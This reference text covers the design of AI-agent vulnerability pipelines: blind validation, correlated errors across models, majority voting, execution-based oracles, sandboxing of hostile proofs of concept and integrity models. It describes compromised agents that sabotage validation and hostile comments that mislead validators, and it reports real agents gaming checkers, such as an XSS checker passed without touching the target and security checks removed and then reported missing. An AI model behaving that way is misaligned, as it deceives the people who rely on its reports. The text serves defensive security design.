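A blind validator may reject a real flaw because it lacks the insight that led the discovery agent to it. Under pwnkit's documented policy, missing a real finding is preferable to confirming a false one. One example in its documentation is an attack on a chatbot that works only after eight earlier turns of conversation. The verifying agent sends only the last message, the attack fails, and the scanner drops the finding. Many real vulnerabilities also need several steps, such as logging in, changing a setting and reconnecting, so a blind validator must receive the whole sequence and the starting conditions.

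Agarwal describes a real flaw that every reviewing agent rejected. It was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its storage, in lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. The reviewers argued that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver it. Another agent, told to search for other combinations of the file's dimensions, found a 4.8 KB file that worked. The flaw was later assigned CVE-2026-41254.

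The agents had the right code but had not found the right input. Agarwal did not separately test the effect of withholding the reasoning, and some reviewers in the pipeline receive a full summary, so withholding it may not have caused the rejection. The pipeline rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, but Agarwal did not measure how many of those were real.

*Gaming the Judge* more directly measures the harm from withholding the agent's reasoning. Without the agents' original, honest reasoning, most judges recognised fewer of the tasks that had succeeded, and one model's recall fell by about 13 points. This is probably because a list of clicks and screenshots is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. A validator with the source code can work out more for itself, but it could have the same difficulty with a flaw spread across several files.

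A compromised discovery agent can also exploit blind validation by reporting a real flaw but leaving out a necessary setting or attaching an input that doesn't quite work. The validator then rejects the finding, and the flaw remains even though the record shows that the agent reported it. This is harder to recognise than suppression, because an honest agent might have made the same omission.

An "unsettled" verdict helps only if someone follows it up. When Cloudflare's agents lack a tool or an environment, they can request it on a shared list, and the system runs the task again once a person supplies it instead of rejecting the finding. In one recent entry, an agent asked for a FreeBSD machine to confirm a proof of concept.

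### A second pass over individual claims

The usual remedy for this drawback is to reveal the discovery agent's original argument after the blind verdict, one claim at a time. A separate agent splits the argument into checkable statements, such as "a file smaller than 10 KB triggers the overflow" or "the flaw appears only when caching is on". A validator in another fresh session then checks each one separately, as Liu and Gao do with tool notes.

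The pipeline then returns the confirmed statements to a validator, without the argument that connected them, and the validator reconsiders the finding. In the lcms2 case, a confirmed statement about the small file would have removed the reason for the rejection. The pipeline keeps the discovery agent's confidence and recommendation hidden throughout. It also keeps the first verdict on record so that reviewers can see which fact changed the verdict.

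Repeating the whole review is riskier. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an experiment in which a second round raised false positives by 62%. As with resubmissions, only new evidence should reopen a rejected finding.

Checking claims separately can miss a false conclusion drawn from true statements. In the length-check example, the file does crash the program, and the program does reach the length check just before the crash, but these facts don't show that the check is at fault. The list of claims must also include the conclusion, "removing the check makes the program safe", so that the validator tests it.

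The second pass also gives a false claim another chance. If the blind validator wrongly accepts a false claim with probability *a*, and the second pass wrongly restores a rejected one with probability *b*, then

*P(false claim accepted) = a + (1 − a)b*

If the blind validator wrongly rejects a true finding with probability *r*, and the second pass restores it with probability *s*, then

*P(true finding lost) = r(1 − s)*

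Suppose *a* and *b* are both 5%, *r* is 15% and *s* is 60%. The second pass cuts the share of true findings lost from 15% to 6%, but almost doubles the share of false claims accepted, from 5% to 9.75%. An attacker who tailors the wording of claims to the second pass could raise *b*. A restored finding should therefore go to a person or a further test before it reaches the repair agent.

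## When validators share the discovery agent's errors

Blind validation hides the discovery agent's argument from the validator, but the validator can still reach the same wrong conclusion. Suppose the image-reading library passes the width through a macro called `SAFE_WIDTH`, which only converts the number to another type. An honest discovery agent misinterprets the name and reports that the width is checked. A second copy of the same model, which sees only the code, will probably make the same mistake. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, although the second verdict adds almost no evidence.

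In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this problem *monoculture collapse*, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They distinguish it from *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the evidence independently. Running the validator in a fresh session protects against conformity bias but not against monoculture collapse.

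### What two agents can still have in common

Two sessions of the same model often make the same choice on the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time and 18 gave their code branch the same name. Anderson therefore argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent's monitor should always be a different model, ideally from a different family.

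Even models from different companies are trained on overlapping public code and text, so a common misconception about what a library function checks could end up in all of them. A security team can't change this overlap, so it also needs some checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as an oracle.

Agents that share a tool can make the same error, whichever models they run on. If both agents use a search tool that skips automatically generated files, neither will see a caller in those files that fails to check the width. Adding another tool may not help, since four of the tools in Evron's demonstration skipped the same file because of the same rule. The validator needs a second way to get the evidence, and the team should compare which files each method covered.

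Hostile text in a repository file reaches every agent that opens the file. Yu and colleagues found that a planted error did far more damage when all the agents read it than when only one did. One way to keep the agents from all reading the same hostile text is to have a program remove the comments from one validator's copy of the code. But an attacker can also hide misleading text in function names and text strings, which would remain.

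Agents may also be able to communicate through a channel that nobody intended. In July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Isolating agents fully requires separate accounts, storage and package caches as well as separate sessions. A team could test the isolation by putting a harmless codeword in the discovery agent's workspace and searching the validator's session records for it.

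### The chance that two validators both accept a false claim

Suppose two validators each wrongly accept a false claim with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation *r*. Then

*P(both accept) = e² + r × e × (1 − e)*

The first term is the probability if the errors are unrelated. The second is the covariance, which is how much the validators' tendency to make the same mistakes adds to that probability. At *r* = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 they accept exactly the same false claims. The table uses an error rate of 10%.

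| Correlation *r* | Both accept a false claim | Second accepts a false claim that the first accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If two validators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second validator that catches 90% of false claims overall will catch fewer than half of the false claims that the first one misses.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest how high the correlation can be in security work. By this reference's calculation, the misses of GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol have a correlation of about 0.56. The highest possible value was 0.63, because the models missed different numbers of the 265 flaws (63 for GPT-6 sol and 117 for GPT-5.6 sol). These errors were missed flaws, not wrongly accepted claims, and a less similar pair of models might have a lower correlation.

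### Attackers who select what passes

Teams usually measure the error rate *e* on honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose false claims that the validators will accept. If the validators use commercial models, the attacker can privately test false claims on the same models first.

If the attacker's claims resemble the honest mistakes, the 10% error rate from the table means the attacker needs about 10 attempts on average to find a claim that fools one validator. Finding one that fools both takes about 100 attempts if their errors are unrelated, and about 18 if the correlation is 0.5. Once the attacker has such a claim, validators that behave consistently will accept it almost every time. Adding an independent validator makes the search ten times longer, but an automated attacker may be able to make 100 attempts. The 1% in the table therefore greatly underestimates this attacker's success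 rate.

A team can get a more realistic figure by having its own testers search for false claims that the validators accept, then reporting how many attempts the testers needed. Keeping the validators' exact instructions secret should make an attacker's private trials less accurate, but the attacker can still learn from similar models.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap. The method relies on the versions failing independently.

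Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

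Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independent failures would have produced. One California program failed on fewer than 0.1% of all tests, but its failures included all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be so difficult that people working separately make the same mistakes there. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, the false claims that survive an early filter in a vulnerability pipeline may be the ones most models accept.

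The programs were short, and the researchers warned that the result might not apply to other software. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

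### Correlated errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

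More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. On the first leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the same company had built both models, and about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation (a typical difference between models) higher. Choosing the best model from each of two companies may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

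These agreement rates can't be used as *r* in the formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas *r* depends on how often they are wrong about the same questions. When a validator must accept or reject a claim, only one wrong answer is possible, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1–0.3. But these were numerical forecasts, where an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation could be much lower for validators judging code.

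Trad and colleagues' attacks on software repair agents provide evidence that models from different companies can share errors. Of the 750 altered bug reports, 206 fooled all three models tested, twice the roughly 103 expected if the models' failures had been unrelated. Some reports were more convincing than others, and an attacker can keep the convincing ones and discard the rest.

### What a different model adds

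A different model can catch mistakes specific to the first. Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Cloudflare's use of different models for discovery and validation should reduce this problem, but not errors caused by hostile text that both models read or faulty tools that both use.

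A less accurate validator can be more useful if its errors are different. When two validators have error rates *e₁* and *e₂*, the formula becomes

*P(both accept) = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))*

Two validators with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors both accept 5.5% of false claims. If the second validator's error rate is 20% but the correlation is only 0.1, both accept 3.2%. A team should therefore choose a pair by testing both models on the same false claims and counting the ones both accept. It should also count the real findings that either model rejects, because a less accurate validator may reject more of them.

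### Mandiant's repeated validation

In August 2026, Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, described its internal pipeline for finding vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the pipeline found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code.

One group of agents drafts a threat model of the software, and a person reviews it. Other agents locate the places where user input enters, collect the relevant code and propose possible flaws. Several validation agents then examine each proposal at a high *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random. A final agent reads their reasoning and verdicts and classifies the proposal as confirmed, disproven or rejected. A Mandiant consultant then tries to reproduce each confirmed flaw by running a proof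 of concept, and discards any they can't reproduce.

According to Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026), the high temperature lets the validators explore more possibilities and gives the final agent more to work with. Google gives no error rate for this stage and doesn't say that the validators use different models. The validators share the threat model, so an error in it that the human reviewer misses could lead all of them to reject the same real flaw. The consultants' tests can remove false alarms from the confirmed findings, but they don't recover real flaws that the agents have rejected.

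### What repeated sampling adds

Running a model several times reduces random mistakes. Suppose a validator has a certain chance of accepting a particular false claim each time it runs. The table shows what happens over five runs, if the runs differ only by chance.

| Chance of accepting in one run | A majority of five accept | All five accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
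| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote helps with the first two claims but makes the third more likely to pass. Requiring all five runs to accept is stricter but rejects more true findings. A real flaw that the model recognises in 90% of single runs would pass only 59% of the time. Neither rule stops a claim that the model always accepts, and an attacker would look for such claims.

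The correlation between two runs of the same model depends on how much the chance of acceptance varies from claim to claim:

*r = Var(a) ÷ [e(1 − e)]*

Here *a* is the chance of accepting a particular false claim, *e* is its average over all false claims, and Var(*a*) is its variance. If every false claim has a 10% chance of being accepted, *r* is 0, and a second run is as useful as an independent validator with the same error rate. If the model always accepts one in ten false claims and always rejects the rest, *r* is 1 and a second run adds nothing.

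A higher temperature may reduce this correlation by making the verdicts less consistent, but it can also make each verdict less accurate. Some evidence suggests that it adds little variety. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix the lack of variety in a model's output, including its code.

Repeated runs can still show which findings are uncertain. If three of five runs confirm a flaw and two reject it, the pipeline should send the finding to a person with the evidence from both sides, instead of reporting only the majority result.

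### Groups that agree too early

In Mandiant's pipeline, one validator that finds the decisive line of code could in principle outweigh all the others, because the final agent reads the validators' reasoning. Anthropic tested whether groups of agents make good use of evidence that only one member has. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one.

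Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they did not share or use the evidence properly. Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people settle on what everyone already knows and either withhold their own information or don't argue for it strongly enough.

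Validators could fail in the same way if three read only callers that check the width and a fourth found a caller that doesn't. Each validator should therefore record its evidence and verdict before any discussion. The agent that combines the verdicts should check every piece of evidence that only one validator reported.

Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to the case of a compromised discovery agent. A listener made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the listener could notice contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A vulnerability pipeline may produce no contradictions to notice if only the discovery agent has examined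 the code.

### Coordinated and separate searches

Anthropic also compared two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In one, 45 agents running the model Mythos Preview shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which were new and valid. In the other, agents running the same model worked separately on assigned sections of code. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the agents working separately found 21, but only 12 appeared in both sets.

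The totals aren't directly comparable because the coordinated agents processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per amount of text processed. The different coverage also makes the overlap in findings unsuitable for a capture-recapture estimate.

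Even so, the coordinated agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. The same model can therefore find different flaws when agents divide up the search differently. Validators benefit less from this variety because they all examine the code that the finding identifies.

### When majority voting helps

Majority voting works well when each validator is usually right about the claim and their errors are mostly independent. If three independent validators each have a 10% chance of accepting a false claim, a majority will accept it 2.8% of the time.

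If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a hostile comment in the file, misleads all the validators at once, adding validators cannot reduce the error rate below 5%.

| Number of validators | Independent errors only | With a 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

An attacker who can plant that comment doesn't have to rely on a 5% chance. If the comment reliably misleads the validators, the majority will be wrong almost every time, no matter how many validators there are.

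Many fault-tolerance results assume a limit on the number of faulty components. With 2*f* + 1 validators, a majority vote gives the right answer as long as no more than *f* are wrong, so seven validators can tolerate three faulty ones. This guarantee does not apply if one tampered tool corrupts all seven. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

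A team should therefore count how many separate things an attacker would have to corrupt, not the number of validators. Two validators that use different models and tools, with one reading the code with the comments removed, may offer more protection than seven copies of the same agent.

The team must also decide what to do when validators disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A vulnerability pipeline has no equally safe default. Closing a disputed finding may leave a real flaw in place, and acting on it may damage sound code. The pipeline can hold the finding until a person investigates it or a test runs the code.

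## Proof by execution and what it leaves unproved

When validators disagree about a finding, running the code can settle part of the dispute. An oracle such as a crash detector is an ordinary program, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it, and it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. But its result depends on what it ran and how.

As in blind validation, the pipeline takes its own copy of a fixed version of the original source. It builds the program in a clean environment and runs the PoC, while a separate program that the agents can't edit records the result. For the buffer flaw in the image-reading library, the build can include AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses and stops the program when an access falls outside a buffer. The pipeline should also run a normal image through the same build. If that image causes the same error, the PoC result isn't evidence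 that the malformed width is responsible.

### Evidence that a program can check

*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, describes how the company XBOW uses ordinary code to check the vulnerabilities its AI agents claim to find. One example is SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a database command. An agent that claims to have found this flaw must supply two web requests, one that makes the database wait one second with `SLEEP(1)` and one that makes it wait five with `SLEEP(5)`. The checker sends both requests itself and tests whether the second takes about four seconds longer.

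A busy server could explain one slow response, but a delay that changes with the number in the request is much harder to explain unless the database ran the command. A written argument could not provide that evidence. A compromised agent might still submit two unrelated requests that happen to take one and five seconds. The checker could prevent this by choosing new delays after the agent submits its requests and inserting them itself, though this is this reference's suggestion and not part of the talk.

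XBOW also plants "flags", random strings in places that an outsider should be unable to read, such as the server's file system. An agent that returns a flag must have reached it, but may not have used the route it claims. Dolan-Gavitt advises changing default passwords first, because agents otherwise collect many flags by logging in as the administrator.

The argument for requiring such strict evidence is that vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose a validator is right 99% of the time and examines a million places in some code, 100 of which are flawed. It will flag 99 real flaws and about 10,000 places without flaws, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

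Some of those false alarms still get through when the checker accepts weak evidence. To prove that a website exposes its server's files, an agent could supply a request that returns the server's password file. One of XBOW's agents made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine instead. A stricter checker requires a script that can fetch any specified file, but it will reject some real flaws that expose only certain files.

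Agents also found ways to satisfy the checker without finding a flaw. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the checker opened a web address and looked for a pop-up message. It didn't check the type of address, so one agent submitted an address that contained the pop-up command itself and never used the target site. Another agent exploited the absence of a browser protection that XBOW had switched off. These agents found such gaps without an attacker controlling them, so a team should expect a compromised agent to look for similar gaps.

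### Four questions about a finding

In the earlier example of a crash blamed on a length check, the PoC was sound but the fix was harmful, so a team needs to ask four separate questions.

| Question | What a sound PoC contributes | In the length-check example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the behaviour occur? | An answer | The file with a 260-byte comment crashes the program |
| Does it cross a security boundary? | Some help, if it starts with only an attacker's access | A stranger's file can stop the program, which matters more on a server than on a desktop |
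| Is the stated cause right? | Often only the place where the failure appeared | The finding blames the length check, but the fault is an unset pointer |
| Is the suggested fix right? | Nothing, because it runs on the code before the fix | Removing the check would allow a buffer overflow |

One way to test the cause is to apply the suggested change and see whether the crash stops. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports doing this for some of the web vulnerabilities checked by hand. The test can rule out a change that has no effect, but it can't confirm the cause, because deleting the length check also stops the crash.

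A better test uses an input for which the competing explanations predict different results. Suppose the function also jumps to the cleanup routine when a file ends too early. If the length check is at fault, the program should report an error and exit normally when given a truncated file with a short comment. If the pointer is at fault, the program should crash on that file too, even though the comment passes the length check. One extra run is enough to distinguish the two explanations, but the validator must choose the input itself because a compromised agent would leave it out.

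### What OpenAI's kernel counts establish

OpenAI tried proof by execution on a large scale with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its paper *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that one run of the company's pipeline validated 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. Such a flaw lets an ordinary user gain root access, which means full control of the machine. The run used an unreleased model and cost about $1.2 million.

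Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the counts at each stage. One group of agents narrowed the search to the roughly 7% of the kernel that low-privileged users can reach and that matters for security. A second group searched that code for flaws.

| Count | What the agents produced | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,308 | Possible bugs found in the code | Agents suspected a flaw |
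| 1,724 | Bugs triggered in isolated virtual machines | The behaviour occurred |
| 1,169 | Exploits that gained root with a standard system's protections switched on | An ordinary user could cross a security boundary |
| 948 | Distinct flaws behind those exploits, each with a generated patch | How many separate flaws need repair, but not whether the patches are right |

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root through a different, previously unknown flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits worked and crossed a real boundary, which settled the first two questions but not the third, because they used the wrong flaw. Repairing the assigned flaw would have left the other one open. OpenAI tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

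A compromised discovery agent could create this mismatch deliberately. It could attach a working exploit for one flaw to a finding in which it blames sound code elsewhere. A validator that checks only for root access would confirm the finding, and the repair agent would then edit the wrong code.

The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the 2,308 candidates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, incorrect analysis by the model accounted for 3% of the remaining findings. That would be about 18 of the 584, so a failed reproduction was very weak evidence that a candidate was false.

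The patches rest on different evidence. OpenAI gave the model the relevant source and told it to run static checks, follow the practices of nearby code and look for variants of the same flaw. OpenAI qualifies its claim about the results, saying in a passage quoted by The Indian Express that it believes AI-generated patches can be correct and withstand variants of an attack "with human expert-guided iteration". Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

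### A review before and after the test

Some flaws never cause a crash, so the PoC has to define what counts as failure. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for code that can have such flaws. It examines roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that check a computer's software as it starts. In one past flaw, such a chip accepted commands without checking the caller's privileges.

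One agent summarises the project's design, and others search its files for flaws. A sceptical reviewer reads each finding and closes those that the source code doesn't support. For each remaining finding, another agent writes a proof of concept as a test in the project's test system. The reviewer then examines the finding again, along with the test, its output and the exact changes to the files.

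Between the test and the second review, an ordinary program marks the PoC unverified unless at least one test command ran and the agent changed only test code. This catches cases where the agent removes a security check and then reports that the check is missing, as Cloudflare's agents sometimes did. The program can change the agent's claim from verified to unverified, but not the reverse.

The check counts build files as test code, so a PoC could switch off a production check by changing a build setting. It also ignores whether the test passed, because a test can pass either by triggering a flaw or by confirming that the code is safe, and the second review has to determine which happened.

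That review also rejects a test that is true by construction. Suppose a compromised agent claims that the library accepts forged signatures. Its test replaces the signature checker with a stand-in that always returns "valid", then gives the library a forged file and confirms that the library accepts it. The test changes no production code, but it would pass however well the real checker worked. An agent can also call an internal function directly with dangerous data that the public entry point would filter out. Since the second reviewer is a language model, a team could add a mechanical check by running the PoC on a version known to be free of the claimed flaw. If the PoC reports the flaw there too, its result is not evidence that the flaw exists.

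MJOLNIR's tests were a good guide to which findings were real. On OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, maintainers confirmed all 15 findings that had a verified PoC. On a third project, a test against a software stand-in appeared to show forbidden access, but both maintainers rejected the finding because the real hardware prevents that access. A test therefore also has to reproduce the protections around the code in the real system.

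### Permissions and intended behaviour

A crash detector can work without information about a program's purpose, but a program with a permission flaw may run normally while giving a file to the wrong person. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes a missing authorisation check as an absence of code that depends on the rules of a particular application. An oracle therefore needs those rules to recognise the flaw.

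The same researchers had agents examine about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities and ran a PoC for each against a local copy of the site. A second group of agents discarded about half of the reports, and when people checked the rest, many were false alarms. In two of these, the reported behaviour did occur but crossed no security boundary. In the first, an automated workflow exposed login details for several important services, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's code could start it. In the second, an agent reported that one user could reach another user's data, but the application's rules gave both users access to it.

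Planted flags can test some permission rules. XBOW's staff placed them by hand in areas such as other users' private profile fields, and an agent found a way past the permission checks in Redmine, a project-management system. Whoever places a flag decides what should be private, so the discovery agent must not choose the location. Flags can reveal exposed secrets but not unauthorised changes to somebody's account. Some home storage devices also deliberately let users read every file, as Dolan-Gavitt notes, so reading a flag there would not prove a vulnerability.

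MJOLNIR gives its agents written rules in a document of at most 90 lines, which lists what the project trusts and what it must protect. When MacDonald and colleagues removed this document, the share of open findings that maintainers judged real fell from 100% to 76.2% on one project. Even with written rules, pairs of maintainers agreed only 51% of the time on 56 findings that more than one maintainer judged. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and another to whether a required protection was missing. The 100% figure depends partly on how the researchers settled such disputes.

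*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* suggests that agents could write oracles for each application, which might greatly widen the range of flaws a team can test for. But if the discovery agent writes the oracle, it decides what counts as a violation, and the test again depends on that agent's account, which the test was meant to replace. The team should take the oracle's rules from the application's owners or from a separate agent that reads the design documents.

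### Real flaws that fail to reproduce

A flaw may depend on hardware, settings or timing that the test environment lacks. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes a kernel bug that required two parts of the system to act within a very short interval. The fuzzer, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, produced a crash but no reliable way to repeat it. An agent worked out the cause and wrote a PoC after many failed attempts over several hours.

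A single failed run is weak evidence that an intermittent flaw is absent. If a PoC triggers the flaw in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and reaching 95% takes about 300 runs. A validator that allows only three runs will wrongly reject the finding about 97% of the time.

MJOLNIR therefore keeps a finding open as "unverified" when its PoC fails. The reviewer closes it only if the attempt uncovers something that prevents the attack, such as a check that earlier readers missed. On OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, three of the four findings without a verified PoC were real. Some flaws in these chips can never have a verified PoC, because they are missing defences against physical interference, which the software tests can't imitate.

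The reviews that rely on reading lost more real bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested the pipeline on 34 known bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the search agents found 18, and the reviewers wrongly closed eight of those. Seven of the eight were lost in the first review, before any attempt to reproduce them. With Gemini 4 Argon, the reviewers wrongly closed only two of 19. The instruction to assume that any code the reviewer can't locate is safe may contribute to these losses. It reduces false alarms but has the same effect as a false assurance. A team that can do more test runs could use the first review to rank findings and close them only after trying to reproduce them.

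Keeping a finding open after its PoC fails also limits what a compromised agent gains by attaching one that doesn't quite work. The validator can write its own PoC from the narrow claim, so that how the finding is resolved doesn't depend on the agent's version.

### Running a hostile proof of concept

A PoC from a compromised discovery agent is an attacker's program, and the validator has to run it. The program could steal passwords, attack other machines or alter the tools used to check the next finding. An input file is somewhat safer than a script because it can act only through the program that reads it, but it may exploit a real flaw in that program and take control.

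Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes defences for a very similar situation. Elastic, a search software company, pays outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. Its AI agents assess the reports and sometimes carry out the steps in them. The designers assume that a report may contain hostile code or instructions aimed at the agents.

The system uses two virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. The first analyses the report and never runs code from it. The system creates the second only if the analysis recommends a test. Both start from a fixed image and shut down after 30 minutes, so a hostile PoC can't leave anything behind for the next report. MJOLNIR, by contrast, keeps build outputs and caches between PoCs to save time. This is reasonable under its assumption that the code being examined doesn't try to manipulate it, but a compromised agent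 could use those files to influence later tests.

Elastic chose virtual machines because containers, a lighter way to separate programs, share the host's kernel. A PoC that takes over a shared kernel may escape its container, and OpenAI's hundreds of kernel exploits show how much this risk matters. Elastic runs the test script in a container inside the disposable virtual machine. The script has no internet access, can't modify its workspace and stops after five minutes. Each machine receives only the credentials it needs. The agents can't post messages or open tickets themselves, and a person makes the final decision on every report.

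Isolation protects the team's systems, but a hostile script can still print a perfect imitation of an AddressSanitizer report, and an agent that reads the output may accept it as real. In Elastic's design, the tested products run in separate containers from the script, so an oracle could monitor the product's container for a crash and ignore the script's output.

Strict limits can also hide real flaws. If each attempt takes five seconds, a five-minute limit allows 60 attempts, and a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts has about a 45% chance of appearing at least once. The team should treat a finding as unsettled if its test times out, and can repeat the test on a fresh machine.

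## Limits on what a finding can change

A confirmed finding can still contain a false cause and a harmful fix, so a pipeline needs controls that work even after a false claim has passed validation. The pipeline applies these controls at intake, during repair, when it checks the proposed change, and at release.

### Two older models of integrity

Computer security had rules for untrusted data long before AI agents existed. K. J. Biba described one set of rules in a 1977 MITRE Corporation report, and recent work on agents' memory, such as *SAFE-Mem* (2026), still cites it. Biba's model gives every program and piece of data a level of *integrity*, or trustworthiness.

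*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises Biba's two rules. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. *SPA* (2026), a system that controls how information flows through agents, describes the purpose as keeping untrustworthy data from influencing an action that needs trustworthy input.

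A discovery agent reads code and bug reports from strangers, so under these rules its findings have low integrity and can't authorise a change to a released product. But the repair agent reads the same code and drops to the same level. If a team applied the rules strictly, no agent could fix the product. Something outside the agents has to raise a change's integrity level before its release.

The Clark–Wilson model, which grew out of commercial record-keeping, offers a way to limit what a finding can change. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) builds on two of its ideas. A *well-formed transaction* is an approved procedure that keeps data valid, and nobody may change the data in any other way. *Separation of duty* means no one can complete a sensitive operation alone. For example, a clerk who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

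*enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, rejects Clark–Wilson as its main model and calls it overengineered for assistants that people operate through chat. But it borrows Clark–Wilson's idea of well-formed transactions for a buffer that can undo actions. Clark–Wilson probably suits a repair pipeline better, because the pipeline performs the same few operations every time and a program can check each one.

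### Rules at intake

At intake, an ordinary program checks the finding against a fixed form and rejects entries in the wrong format. The form has fields for the code version, file, line, type of flaw, claimed behaviour and PoC. The program puts everything else, including the explanation and the suggested fix, in a separate field labelled as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes labels like this that follow data through an agent's work, so a summary of an untrusted explanation would keep the label.

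The program also records the provenance of each claim, so that the team can withdraw a compromised agent's claims later.

Finally, a finding has no authority to set priorities or grant permissions. The discovery agent can suggest a severity, but a separate component sets the priority from facts such as where the code runs and what the validator reproduced. A team could easily let findings grant permissions by accident. If the repair agent may edit any file that a finding names, a compromised discovery agent can make the signature-checking code editable just by naming it.

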